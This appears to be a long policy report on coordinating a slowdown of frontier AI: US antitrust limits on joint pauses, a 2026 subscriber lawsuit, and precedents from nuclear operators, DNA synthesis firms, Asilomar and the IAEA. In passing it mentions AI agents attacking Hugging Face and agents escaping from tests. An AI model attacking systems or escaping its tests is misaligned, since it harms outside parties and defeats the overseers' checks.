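A government also started the international effort on control of AI that a developer has come closest to joining. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, on 30 November Hassabis endorsed Prime Minister Burnham's plan for a G20 compact, two days after Burnham had spoken to him and Amodei. There is no text yet for a company or country to sign.

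## Whether competing developers may lawfully agree to slow down

American competition law may forbid AI companies from agreeing to slow down, as many people now want them to. When rivals agree to produce less or release products later, their customers usually lose, so courts are suspicious of such agreements even if the companies mean well. This affects who can start international coordination, because if a joint slowdown is illegal, a developer can still propose one but can't settle the terms with its rivals until a government permits it.

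### How a court would judge an agreement to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the central American antitrust law, bans agreements "in restraint of trade". A court would first look for an agreement, and a company has not made one if it slows down by itself or copies a rival that has slowed down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts have declined to find a violation merely because rivals react to each other. Anthropic's six-week delay and 14-day wait therefore raise little concern if Anthropic decided on them alone, and OpenAI could independently adopt the same wait. Amodei's "race to the top" is also fairly safe because it needs no agreement.

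If the rivals did agree, a court would have to choose between two standards. Courts condemn agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output "per se", meaning without hearing the companies' reasons, because such agreements so rarely benefit anyone else. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. A joint pause is, at least in form, a limit on output, because the companies promise to stop developing and releasing products. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, Felstead (2026) considers this a key barrier.

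Courts sometimes apply the gentler standard to a limit on output, either because they have little experience with that type of agreement or because the product could not exist without some agreement between competitors. Sports teams, for instance, have to agree on the rules of the game. Rival AI models can exist without such an agreement, so developers would probably have to argue that courts have little experience with agreements like their pause.

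Even then, safety might not count as a benefit. The National Society of Professional Engineers argued to the Supreme Court that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public, because engineers who competed on price would do worse and more dangerous work. The Court called this "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Congress had already decided that competition produces better results, and an industry could not decide otherwise. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause that follows a failed test, since the risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any sale. But a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, so the two cases differ mainly in scale.

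Even if the Justice Department accepted a joint slowdown, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general and private customers could still sue the companies, and customers who win can collect three times their loss. Suppose, hypothetically, that a year-long slowdown cost 30 million subscribers $1 a month each, or $360 million in total. If the subscribers sued and won, the companies would owe them $1.08 billion. With a one-in-ten chance of losing the case, the companies' expected damages would be $108 million, before legal fees.

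In the payoff example, this risk penalizes developers for slowing down together, when coordination requires penalizing those that don't. If it lowers each developer's payoff by 0.5 a round, a joint slowdown is worth 2.5 instead of 3. The weight a developer must put on the next round to resist cheating then rises from 0.5 to 0.625. If it lowers the payoff by 2, slowing down together is worth no more than racing.

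### From shared bug reports to a joint speed limit

Companies can cooperate on safety in many ways that carry much less legal risk. Felstead's two analyses and Mondaq's lawyers' briefing, *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, suggest roughly this order.

| What rivals do | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Share vulnerabilities, incidents and defences | Low | The information is technical and need not reveal business plans |
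| Agree on common safety tests | Low to moderate | Tests can improve products, but could shut out small rivals |
| Tell each other their release dates | Fairly high | Each can time its own release to suit |
| Pause when a shared auditor reports a failed test | High, but arguable | One company's failure holds back another's product |
| Agree on a limit on pace | Highest | It looks like a limit on output |
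| Obey a limit set by law | None | Obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's public models. Felstead thinks most work of this kind would probably survive a legal challenge. Testing unreleased models would be more useful but riskier, because the tester could learn what a rival was about to launch. If two developers agreed on a minimum price for their safest models, a court could condemn the agreement outright, even if they did so to pay for safety research.

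The legal risk of a pause depends on how firmly the companies commit to it. Of the four versions in *Coordinated Pausing*, voluntary pausing under public pressure raises little concern, while a contract to pause together carries considerable risk. Using a shared auditor is easier to defend than a contract, particularly if the auditor's tests are objective and leave it no discretion. The measures that make a pause more likely to work also make it legally riskier. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties for cheating help developers trust each other, but Felstead notes that they also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement exists.

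OpenAI's charter promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with that rival and start assisting it. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but it would presumably need the rival's consent to help, and the two would then have an agreement under which OpenAI stops competing. Felstead thinks such an agreement could violate Section 1, depending on the details.

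The conditional commitment that Anthropic described in June is harder to classify. A company that says it would slow down if others did has only made a statement, but once a rival publicly agrees, the exchange begins to look like an offer and an acceptance.

### The subscribers' lawsuit

Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed *Buist v. Anthropic* on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (also called xAI) of agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would give subscribers less for their money. According to Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026), they want to represent every individual in the United States who has bought one of these subscriptions since the day of the essay. They seek damages and a court order against joint limits on the speed of development,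 computing power or release dates.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint relies entirely on executives' public statements and press reports, with no leaked emails or confidential witnesses, and describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". In this account, Amodei's essay is the offer and his rivals' replies are the acceptance. Amodei had written that some talks would need a waiver, which the plaintiffs take as a sign that he knew the law might forbid coordination. Altman then said OpenAI would not wait for a waiver, which they take as proof of intent.

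The plaintiffs argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. The engineers lost on much the same point. The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies' safety concerns are fake, and they accept that any company may slow down alone. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

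The public evidence of an actual agreement looks thin, since the September replies set no limit on pace and new releases continued. The plaintiffs' better evidence is a remark by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The remark shows that the rivals were in contact, but not that they discussed limits on pace.

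SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case and have the claims against it arbitrated, which the plaintiffs opposed (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). In November the judge refused to separate SpaceXAI from the other companies (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision does not settle whether anyone made an illegal agreement. Still, a few public statements were enough to prompt a lawsuit within a week, so the companies' lawyers have good reason to worry about a formal pact.

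### Asking permission or going ahead

In his September essay, Amodei wrote that the government did not need to join talks between laboratories but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules. But he added that "we do not believe we need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation" before starting work, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. Lehane also thought the companies did not need a waiver to talk about safety.

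Altman's and Amodei's positions are closer than they sound, because neither claimed that rivals could already agree, without permission, to limit how fast they develop AI. Altman was defending work that would give others confidence in a company's safety, which the law probably allows if the companies keep it to technical matters. Amodei's waiver, as he worded it, would cover conversations.

By October, companies were asking for more than Amodei had described. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

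"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in September, according to Mondaq, meaning that the leading companies would be protecting themselves from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and said that President Trump would set AI policy, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. A month earlier, he had praised the competition among model developers, which a joint slowdown would reduce, as "pretty ferocious" and cited their almost weekly releases, Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026) reports.

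Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming. He thought existing law could accommodate coordination on safety, and said that anyone at a frontier laboratory who had a concern "would get a meeting". Jonathan Kanter, who ran the division under President Biden, agreed that legitimate cooperation on safety and security needs no exemption. But in the remarks Mondaq quotes, these officials do not promise that competitors may agree on how fast to develop AI.

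### What a government could permit

Woodward alluded to a 2014 policy statement in which the Justice Department and the FTC said that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks, such as signs of an intrusion and ways to block it, with little antitrust risk. The same approach would suit information about jailbreaks or dangerous model behaviour. It would not settle questions about release dates or the pace of development, because the statement dealt with technical information and distinguished it from information about companies' prices, output and strategic plans.

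Such a statement also describes only how the two agencies intend to use their own powers. A court may find it persuasive, but it can't stop a subscriber from suing. Congress gave companies firmer protection in 2015, when it exempted them from antitrust law for exchanging information and assistance on cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models, which would probably cover many of the conversations Amodei had in mind. It might not cover a promise to stop training a model, which is not obviously information or assistance.

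The agencies could give broader advice in their guidelines on cooperation between competitors. In December 2024 they withdrew the old guidelines, which dated from 2000, and by July 2026 they were working on new ones, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One of the old guidelines' "safety zones" covered partners that together held no more than 20% of a market, which would be little help to the largest AI developers. Felstead wants the new guidelines to explain when the agencies would weigh a pause under the rule of reason instead of condemning it outright. Companies can also submit a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask how it would respond.

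An existing law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, goes further. It requires courts to apply the rule of reason to work under a contract, and companies that notify the government can limit damages to the actual loss. In the earlier example, they would owe $360 million instead of $1.08 billion. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products, so it may not cover a pause. Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that respond to a defined danger and are transparent, temporary and open to review.

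Congress could avoid this problem by requiring developers to stop at certain capability thresholds. Several bipartisan bills would require safety tests and ways to suspend dangerous systems, but Tam, in *United States*, notes that none has become law. The Justice Department announced AI guidance on 3 December 2026, but it concerns how prosecutors evaluate companies' compliance programmes, according to Eslinger (2026), in *Feds Outline Corporate AI Oversight In Prosecutor Memo*.

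### Europe and China

An American exemption would not protect companies from European law. The European Commission can act without proving a formal agreement if it shows that companies coordinated their behaviour or exchanged information. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) makes this point about pricing software, but a series of public replies from developers about slowing down might raise similar questions. EU rules treat joint research favourably, partly because it can bring new products to market sooner. Developers could use that argument to defend joint research into safety methods, but it would hardly support a pause.

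American law would also apply to an agreement with a Chinese company, since Section 1 covers trade with foreign nations. Congress could write an exemption that included such agreements, but it would not give Zhipu a reason to join, a way to check that Anthropic was complying, or the Chinese government's approval. *China Daily*, a state newspaper, said of Amodei's plan that a global framework "that excludes China is not quite global", according to Tom's Hardware.

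If Chinese developers joined a slowdown, it would be more likely to work, because nobody could gain as much by racing ahead. But customers would have fewer alternatives, so the agreement would be harder to defend under a test that weighs harm to competition.

### A bar, an uncertainty or an excuse?

Some critics think the companies are using antitrust law as an excuse. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, objects to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules under an antitrust waiver. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, by the competition lawyer Miller, makes the milder point that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

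Critics are mostly right that developers don't need an antitrust exemption to share vulnerabilities and run common tests. The Frontier Model Forum has operated since 2023 without one. In April 2026, Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) described OpenAI, Google and Anthropic working together to stop Chinese actors from copying their models. The companies evidently did not think they needed a waiver to protect their own products. But Anthropic had asked regulators for guidance on safety coordination as early as 2024, long before it had a slowdown to explain, which is some evidence that its antitrust concern is sincere.

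The law is less clear on talks about how to measure pace or what a limit should look like, and lawyers have not settled the matter. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) still included a question for its contributors about whether a coordinated slowdown counts as ordinary safety cooperation or needs special protection. The agencies could remove much of this uncertainty without an act of Congress by saying which subjects rivals may discuss and who should be present. Private plaintiffs could still sue, but the companies could show a judge the agencies' guidance.

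A binding agreement to slow down faces a legal barrier that guidance alone probably can't remove. Congress would have to pass an exemption or impose a limit itself. An exemption might be easier to pass because it would not force companies to do anything, but only a legal limit would cover those that preferred not to slow down.

Antitrust law therefore requires governments to take part in any binding slowdown between American rivals, but a developer can still act first. Anthropic could lengthen its 14-day wait now, publish how it checks compliance and let others decide for themselves whether to copy it. It could also ask the US and other governments to make the wait compulsory, which even the plaintiffs suing it say they would not oppose.

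## Industries that organised across borders themselves

Nuclear operators, DNA manufacturers and biologists have started international safety arrangements without waiting for a treaty. Their reasons apply only partly to AI developers. None of these groups stopped its main work for long.

### American nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. That December the American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a nonprofit organisation that inspects their plants. INPO's chairman, William Lee, told the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the industry had seen the need for such a body by April and May. He said utilities had equated safety with obeying the regulations and had learned that this was wrong, according to a meeting transcript in the NRC's *Progress,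 Status & Plans of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1980). In July the NRC (1979) wrote to an industry leader that it had read about the plan in the press. The president's commission on the accident did not recommend that the industry police itself until that autumn, so it was endorsing an idea the utilities already had.

The utilities acted because an accident at one plant could ruin them all. The blogger Devanney emphasises the Price-Anderson Act, a federal liability law that in effect made the owners of nuclear plants insure each other. Public opinion mattered too. In 2011 the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling examined INPO as a possible model for oil companies. It wrote that the reaction to Three Mile Island had kept the American nuclear industry from expanding for over thirty years.

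INPO works by peer review, in which people who run similar plants judge how well a plant is run. When the National Commission studied it, INPO inspected each of 66 sites every two years with a team of about 20. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from utilities for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities just for that inspection. The team spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks at the site, and one or two more on the report.

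INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5, and doesn't make the grades public. Once a year its president reveals them in private to the utilities' chief executives, and any executive whose plant got a 4 has to explain it on the spot. A 5 triggers a shutdown, but INPO had last given one in the late 1980s.

INPO relies on insurance as well as embarrassment. The utilities' mutual insurer charges less for the plants with the best INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equally good oversight, and none had ever left. Few industry associations can make losing membership so costly.

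INPO also tells the NRC about serious problems at particular plants. From December 1984 its inspectors reported widespread safety failings at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where some employees were asleep on the job. INPO's concerns prompted the NRC to order a shutdown. INPO also pressed for new management. A panel it had convened condemned the owner's plan to restart the plant, and in 1988 several top executives lost their jobs.

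World Nuclear Association's *Cooperation in Nuclear Power* quotes INPO's chief executive as saying that a typical nuclear plant ran at 63% of capacity in the early 1980s and 91% by 2010, while automatic shutdowns fell from seven a year to none. He called self-regulation only "one driving factor" in the improvement, and the figures don't show how much of it was due to self-regulation rather than stricter regulation or longer experience.

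The costs suggest that safety helped pay for itself. INPO's 2010 budget was $99 million for 104 reactors, or about $950,000 each. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) cites an INPO executive who says that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs roughly $10 million. At those prices, avoiding one shutdown every ten years would cover a reactor's contribution to INPO, but not the cost of any repairs INPO recommends.

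Critics worry that self-policing gives the government an excuse to do less. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the watchdog group POGO, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the regulator had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself." Camacho reports that the NRC's current chairman has defended plans for fewer inspections by pointing to the industry's strong safety culture. The National Commission gives a worse example from finance. In 2004 the American securities regulator let large investment banks assess their own risks under a voluntary programme. Its chairman called the programme "fundamentally flawed" in 2008, during the financial crisis.

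### Nuclear operators across the Cold War divide

The Chernobyl accident of April 1986 led operators to do something similar internationally. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) held its first meeting in Moscow on 15 May 1989. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Global Nuclear Safety Group Forms*, nearly all of the 150 organisations that ran nuclear plants, in 31 countries, had come to sign its charter. Lord Marshall told them it was sad that "we have needed accidents to persuade us." He headed Britain's Central Electricity Generating Board and became WANO's first chairman.

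WANO was not entirely private. The Soviet Union and many other states owned their nuclear plants, so Moscow must at least have allowed its operators to join. But WANO's members were the organisations that ran reactors, and they did not need a treaty to start it.

Nuclear operators started by visiting each other's plants. According to the World Nuclear Association, within two years staff from every Soviet plant had visited plants in the West, and Western staff had visited every Soviet plant. Peer review took longer. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) dates its first review to 1992, at Paks in Hungary, and by the end of 2009 it had reviewed every commercial plant in the world at least once.

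A team from the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) gives its report to the plant's operator. If the operator ignores it, WANO makes follow-up visits, writes special reports and may eventually confront the company's board. The World Nuclear Association says the US Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has tighter sanctions because it works within one country, with one regulator and one legal system. No international regulator has the power to close a plant that WANO finds dangerous.

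WANO's reviews are even more private than INPO's. In 2012 WANO's president, Vladimir Asmolov, said it should publish them. His colleague Regaldo disagreed, telling Nuclear Engineering International that "people say things differently when they know what they say is public." WANO later began giving each member's chief executive a confidential numerical rating after a review. In a 2017 interview with EPRI Journal, a WANO leader hoped that chief executives would discuss these ratings with each other, as INPO already required its members' chief executives to do. Confidentiality probably makes staff more candid, but it prevents the public from knowing whether an operator has acted on a review's findings.

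The limits of these reviews became clear in 2011, when a tsunami led to meltdowns at the Fukushima plant in Japan. WANO had reviewed plants' operation but not their design. It denied having failed but admitted to "gaps". Members then agreed to cover some design matters, apply sanctions for non-compliance and raise WANO's staffing from 0.3 to 0.8 people per reactor. They also moved to a review every four years, with a follow-up after two, according to WANO's *Peer review*. *By accident or by design?* observes that nuclear safety governance has improved in response to disasters, and argues that states should now deliberately add international monitoring and verification.

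WANO has outlasted the Soviet Union and stayed together despite war between two of its members' countries. It has regional centres in Atlanta, Moscow, Paris and Tokyo. In July 2022, months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Chornobyl plant moved from the Moscow centre to the Paris one (Chornobyl NPP, *ChNPP changes its affiliation to the WANO Paris Centre*, 2022), which allowed it to stay in the association without dealing with Moscow.

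### DNA companies and dangerous orders

DNA synthesis companies compete for customers, as AI developers do. A customer sends a genetic sequence, and the company makes DNA to match. In 2006 a reporter from *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London apartment. The order showed how easily someone might obtain parts of a deadly virus.

In November 2009 five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. One of them was German, so the consortium crossed borders from the start. *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*, founding member ATUM's copy of the announcement, says the five had about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

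Members promise to compare the complete sequence of every order with the consortium's database of regulated pathogens and at least one international sequence database, according to Bionity's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. They also vet the customer, since a vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming if someone else ordered it.

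It is hard to tell how well this works. According to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), a company must show that it can screen orders before the consortium admits it, but the consortium doesn't require another test afterwards. A member's screening could get worse without the others noticing. Testing is also difficult because experts do not always agree on which sequences are dangerous. *Progress and Prospects for a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* describes how a consortium working group tried to create a common test by having four developers of screening tools examine sequences from three groups of controlled organisms. AI developers also struggle to agree on how to measure dangerous capabilities.

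The consortium had 23 members by 2022, and the Institute for Progress's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* puts the consortium's share of the industry at roughly 80%. Companies outside it may screen by their own methods or not at all. High coverage helps less than it seems to, because a malicious buyer needs only one supplier that doesn't screen reliably. If eight out of ten suppliers screen reliably, a buyer who tries three at random has a 53% chance of finding at least one that doesn't, and a buyer who knows which ones don't can go straight to them. An agreement to slow down AI would have a similar weakness.

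Governments built on this work slowly. The US health department issued voluntary screening guidance in 2010, and the consortium later updated its own protocol partly to keep members in line with it, according to SynBioBeta (2018). More than sixteen years after the consortium began, *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, still described screening as a choice made by many major companies, and argued for uniform standards. This is discouraging for those who expect governments to turn a successful private scheme into law. The companies had tested their method and most of the industry was already using it, but a legal requirement did not quickly follow.

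### The biologists' pause

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, a technique called recombinant DNA. At a conference in June 1973, some of them became worried that the technique could create new hazards, such as bacteria that spread cancer-causing genes. The biochemist Paul Berg then led a committee that asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments until an international conference could assess the risks.

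The committee's letter appeared on 26 July 1974. Time's *Doomsday* reports that it covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs. According to *Asilomar Conference*, the committee also asked the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that is the main American funder of medical research, to set up a body to draft safety guidelines.

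Many scientists protested, but the pause was "universally observed", according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. The committee had no inspectors, so this presumably means nobody was known to have broken the pause.

The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 an international group of about 150 scientists, along with lawyers and others, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that research could resume under safety guidelines. In 1976 the NIH issued its own guidelines for the research it funded, and a laboratory that ignored them could lose its grants. Scientists had set the first rules, but the NIH spent years revising them. The memoir of Fredrickson, its director at the time, covers the guidelines up to 1981.

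These biologists competed for discoveries more than for customers, though commercial interest was already growing. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one experiment both alarmed scientists and encouraged entrepreneurs. But no company yet sold a product made with recombinant DNA, so nobody lost sales because of the pause. A pause would have been harder to arrange ten years later.

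### What the arrangements had in common

| | INPO | WANO | Gene synthesis consortium | Recombinant-DNA pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Chernobyl, 1986 | Smallpox DNA order, 2006 | Scientists' concern, 1973 |
| Time from trigger to start | 9 months | 3 years | About 3 years | 13 months |
| Rivalry among members | Low | Low between operators, high between some governments | High | Mostly academic |
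| Cost of compliance | Fees, staff and repairs, partly offset by fewer shutdowns | Low fees, plus any improvements | Screening and refused orders | Seven months without certain experiments |
| Outside checks | Staff from other utilities, and the NRC | Staff from other operators | A test on joining | None |
| Government backing | A regulator that can close plants | Many state-owned members, but no international enforcer | Voluntary guidance from 2010 | NIH guidelines from 1976 |

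Lord Marshall's remark that operators needed accidents fits the nuclear industry, but the DNA companies and the biologists acted on warnings before anyone was hurt. Their examples show that coordination can start before a crisis. However, both groups required less of their members than a limit on the pace of AI would.

### Which conditions hold for AI developers

Frontier AI should be easier to organise because it has few companies. Five DNA companies could cover most of their market, and a similar number of AI developers could cover most of the frontier. Getting newcomers to join is harder. Camacho reports that only one of nine companies in a federal programme for new reactors has joined INPO's scheme for reactor suppliers, even though every American utility with a nuclear plant belongs to INPO. One start-up said it was too early to commit. AI developers would have the same trouble with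 a new company that thought it could catch up by not joining.

AI developers have less reason than nuclear operators to fear each other's accidents. Rees called a history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because an accident at one nuclear plant threatened every operator. By contrast, rival developers kept releasing models after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Amodei urged every company to treat the incident as its own, which would have been unnecessary if customers or governments had already punished the whole industry.

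A liability law could change this. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that six developers had to split equally the damages from any accident that one of them caused. If an accident cost $60 billion, each would pay $10 billion. If a company's five rivals together had a 2% chance each year of causing such an accident, its expected loss from their accidents would be $200 million a year. Inspections that halved the risk would save it an expected $100 million a year, so it would have a selfish reason to help pay for them and to complain about a careless rival. But a government would have to pass the law, and an American law would not make Chinese developers share the damages.

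Utilities mostly had their own territories and did not lose customers to a better-run plant in another state. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* notes that antitrust is less of a concern for regulated utilities than for oil companies. The National Commission also warned that oil companies might not want inspectors from competitors to see their technology. AI developers are more like the oil companies. Anthropic redacted much of METR's review to avoid helping its rivals, and it would presumably be even less willing to let in a team from OpenAI and Google.

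Competition doesn't prevent all cooperation, though. The chemical industry started its Responsible Care programme in Canada in 1985, after a leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people, and by 2011 the programme operated in 53 countries. The American Chemistry Council can expel members for breaking its rules, but the National Commission cites an analysis that found pressure from executives at leading firms mattered more. The Frontier Model Forum also shows that competitors will share safety methods. So competition seems to hinder common standards less than it hinders a common limit on output.

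The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) is the most encouraging precedent for including China. Soviet and Western operators exchanged visits while their governments still had nuclear weapons aimed at each other. Chinese and American AI developers could probably start similarly, for instance by comparing how their agents had escaped from tests. But lessons about civilian reactor safety gave neither side much military advantage, whereas a visit to an AI laboratory might reveal how to build a more capable model. WANO's members could also help each other without producing less electricity.

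Governments could give a private AI body some of the power that INPO gets from its regulator and insurer. The National Commission suggested that Washington could require companies to take part in an industry safety institute to get access to offshore oil. Similarly, a government could buy AI only from members of a safety body that developers had founded. The developers would still have acted first, but a company that left would lose its government contracts. A company that earned little from those contracts could still leave without losing much.

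None of these arrangements is a good precedent for a long slowdown. INPO's members ended up selling more electricity from each plant, and the DNA companies refused only particular orders. The biologists did stop some of their work, but only on named experiments, and they planned a conference to reconsider the ban and asked a government agency to take over the rules. If competition law allowed, AI developers could similarly agree to stop one dangerous kind of training until a set date. But even seven months would be a lot to ask, because a company that kept the promise while a rival broke it could fall from first place to last.

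## How long intergovernmental institutions took to form

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the usual model for an AI inspectorate, took either under four years or over eleven to form, depending on which proposal is counted as the start. Some treaties have taken decades, and many people think that is typical. A common argument for letting developers go first is that governments take too long. By comparison, the biologists of 1974 called for their pause 13 months after they began to worry about recombinant DNA.

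Measuring the delay requires four dates: when someone seriously proposed the institution, when negotiators had a text ready to sign, when the text entered into force, and when outsiders first checked on a member. An institution can exist in law for years before it inspects anything, although histories usually treat entry into force as the founding date. The intervals below are calculated from the month and year of each event, ignoring the day.

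### The plan that failed

Scientists asked for international control of nuclear weapons before any government did. In July 1944 the physicist Niels Bohr urged President Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the American bomb project. In June 1945 a group of physicists from the project, led by James Franck, asked for an international agreement to prevent the bomb's use. Neither appeal succeeded. That September the departing secretary of war, Henry Stimson, recommended a direct American offer to Moscow because he thought the Soviets would not take seriously a proposal from a group of nations. President Truman did not follow his advice, as David Fischer recounts in *History of the IAEA*. Fischer was a South African diplomat who helped draft the agency's statute and later worked there, so he had inside knowledge but was not a neutral observer.

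The first public proposal came on 15 November 1945, when the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada said they would share basic atomic science with other countries once there were enforceable safeguards against its use for weapons. In December the Soviet Union agreed to a UN commission on atomic energy, provided it answered to the Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

An American committee under Dean Acheson, with advisers led by David Lilienthal, then worked out what an institution would have to do. Their report of March 1946 concluded that inspection alone could not keep the world safe if each country ran its own nuclear industry. An international authority would therefore have to own or operate every activity that produced material for bombs, and license and inspect the rest. Once the authority was working, the United States would destroy its bombs.

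In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Bernard Baruch presented a version of this to the UN commission on 14 June, telling delegates that they had to choose between world peace and world destruction. His one major change was to propose that the authority could punish violators without any country being able to veto the punishment.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. States would first sign a convention banning nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months of its entry into force. They would discuss how to check compliance only after that. He also refused to give up the veto.

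Each plan required the other side to take the first risk. Baruch's plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and laboratories while the United States still had the bomb. Gromyko's would have required the United States to destroy its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The side that went first would have been in the same position as the developer in the earlier payoff examples that slows while its rival continues. Neither government was willing to accept that position, even temporarily.

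The two governments had other reasons to refuse. Stalin had started his own bomb programme soon after Hiroshima. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, a Soviet diplomat privately told one of Baruch's aides that his country wanted to pursue its own policies without outside control. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* suggest that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. The Americans never considered concessions on the plan as a whole. During the talks, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which banned the exchange of information even on industrial uses of atomic energy until effective safeguards existed.

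The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on Baruch's proposal on 31 December 1946. According to the Department of Energy, the plan was dead by early 1947, although token debate continued into 1948. In June 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that countries report on their nuclear programmes and accept inspections. Fischer notes that this was similar to what most states accepted twenty years later, except that it would also have covered the two leading powers. The United States and its allies rejected the Soviet proposal as inadequate.

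The Baruch Plan failed because the talks offered no outcome that both the US and Soviet governments preferred to an arms race, not because diplomacy was slow. Gromyko replied within a week, and the commission held about 200 sessions. Leicht thinks talks on AI also lack an outcome that governments would prefer to an arms race.

The United States also tried a method that needed no Soviet consent. Together with Britain and Canada, it bought almost all the uranium mined outside the Soviet bloc, much as it now tries to keep advanced chips from China. Some American officials had assumed that the Soviet Union would need up to 20 years to build a bomb, but it tested one in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

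### An agency in under four years

By 1953 the United States had less to protect by refusing to cooperate. The Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, and American companies were afraid of losing nuclear business to British and Canadian ones. Dwight Eisenhower had become president in January, and Stalin had died in March. On 8 December 1953 Eisenhower proposed a new agency to the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers would give this agency some of their uranium and other bomb material, which it would lend out for peaceful uses. He hoped their remaining stocks would eventually be too small for either side to launch a knock-out blow. He also said the plan could begin without the mutual suspicion that came with any attempt at a complete inspection system.

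The Soviet Union was dismissive at first and insisted on banning nuclear weapons first. On 1 May 1954, the United States told Moscow that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. Britain produced the first draft statute that December. In early 1955, eight countries began negotiating in Washington. The Americans had included five of them because they produced uranium. The eight planned to agree on the text and set up the agency before inviting other countries to join.

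This seems to have helped change the Soviet position, though Fischer doesn't claim to know exactly why it changed. On 18 July 1955, with the eight-nation talks well under way, the Soviet Union agreed to take part and promised the agency 50 kilograms of uranium-235. It joined the drafting group in February 1956, along with Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India. The twelve countries finished drafting in eight weeks, mostly by building on the original eight's draft.

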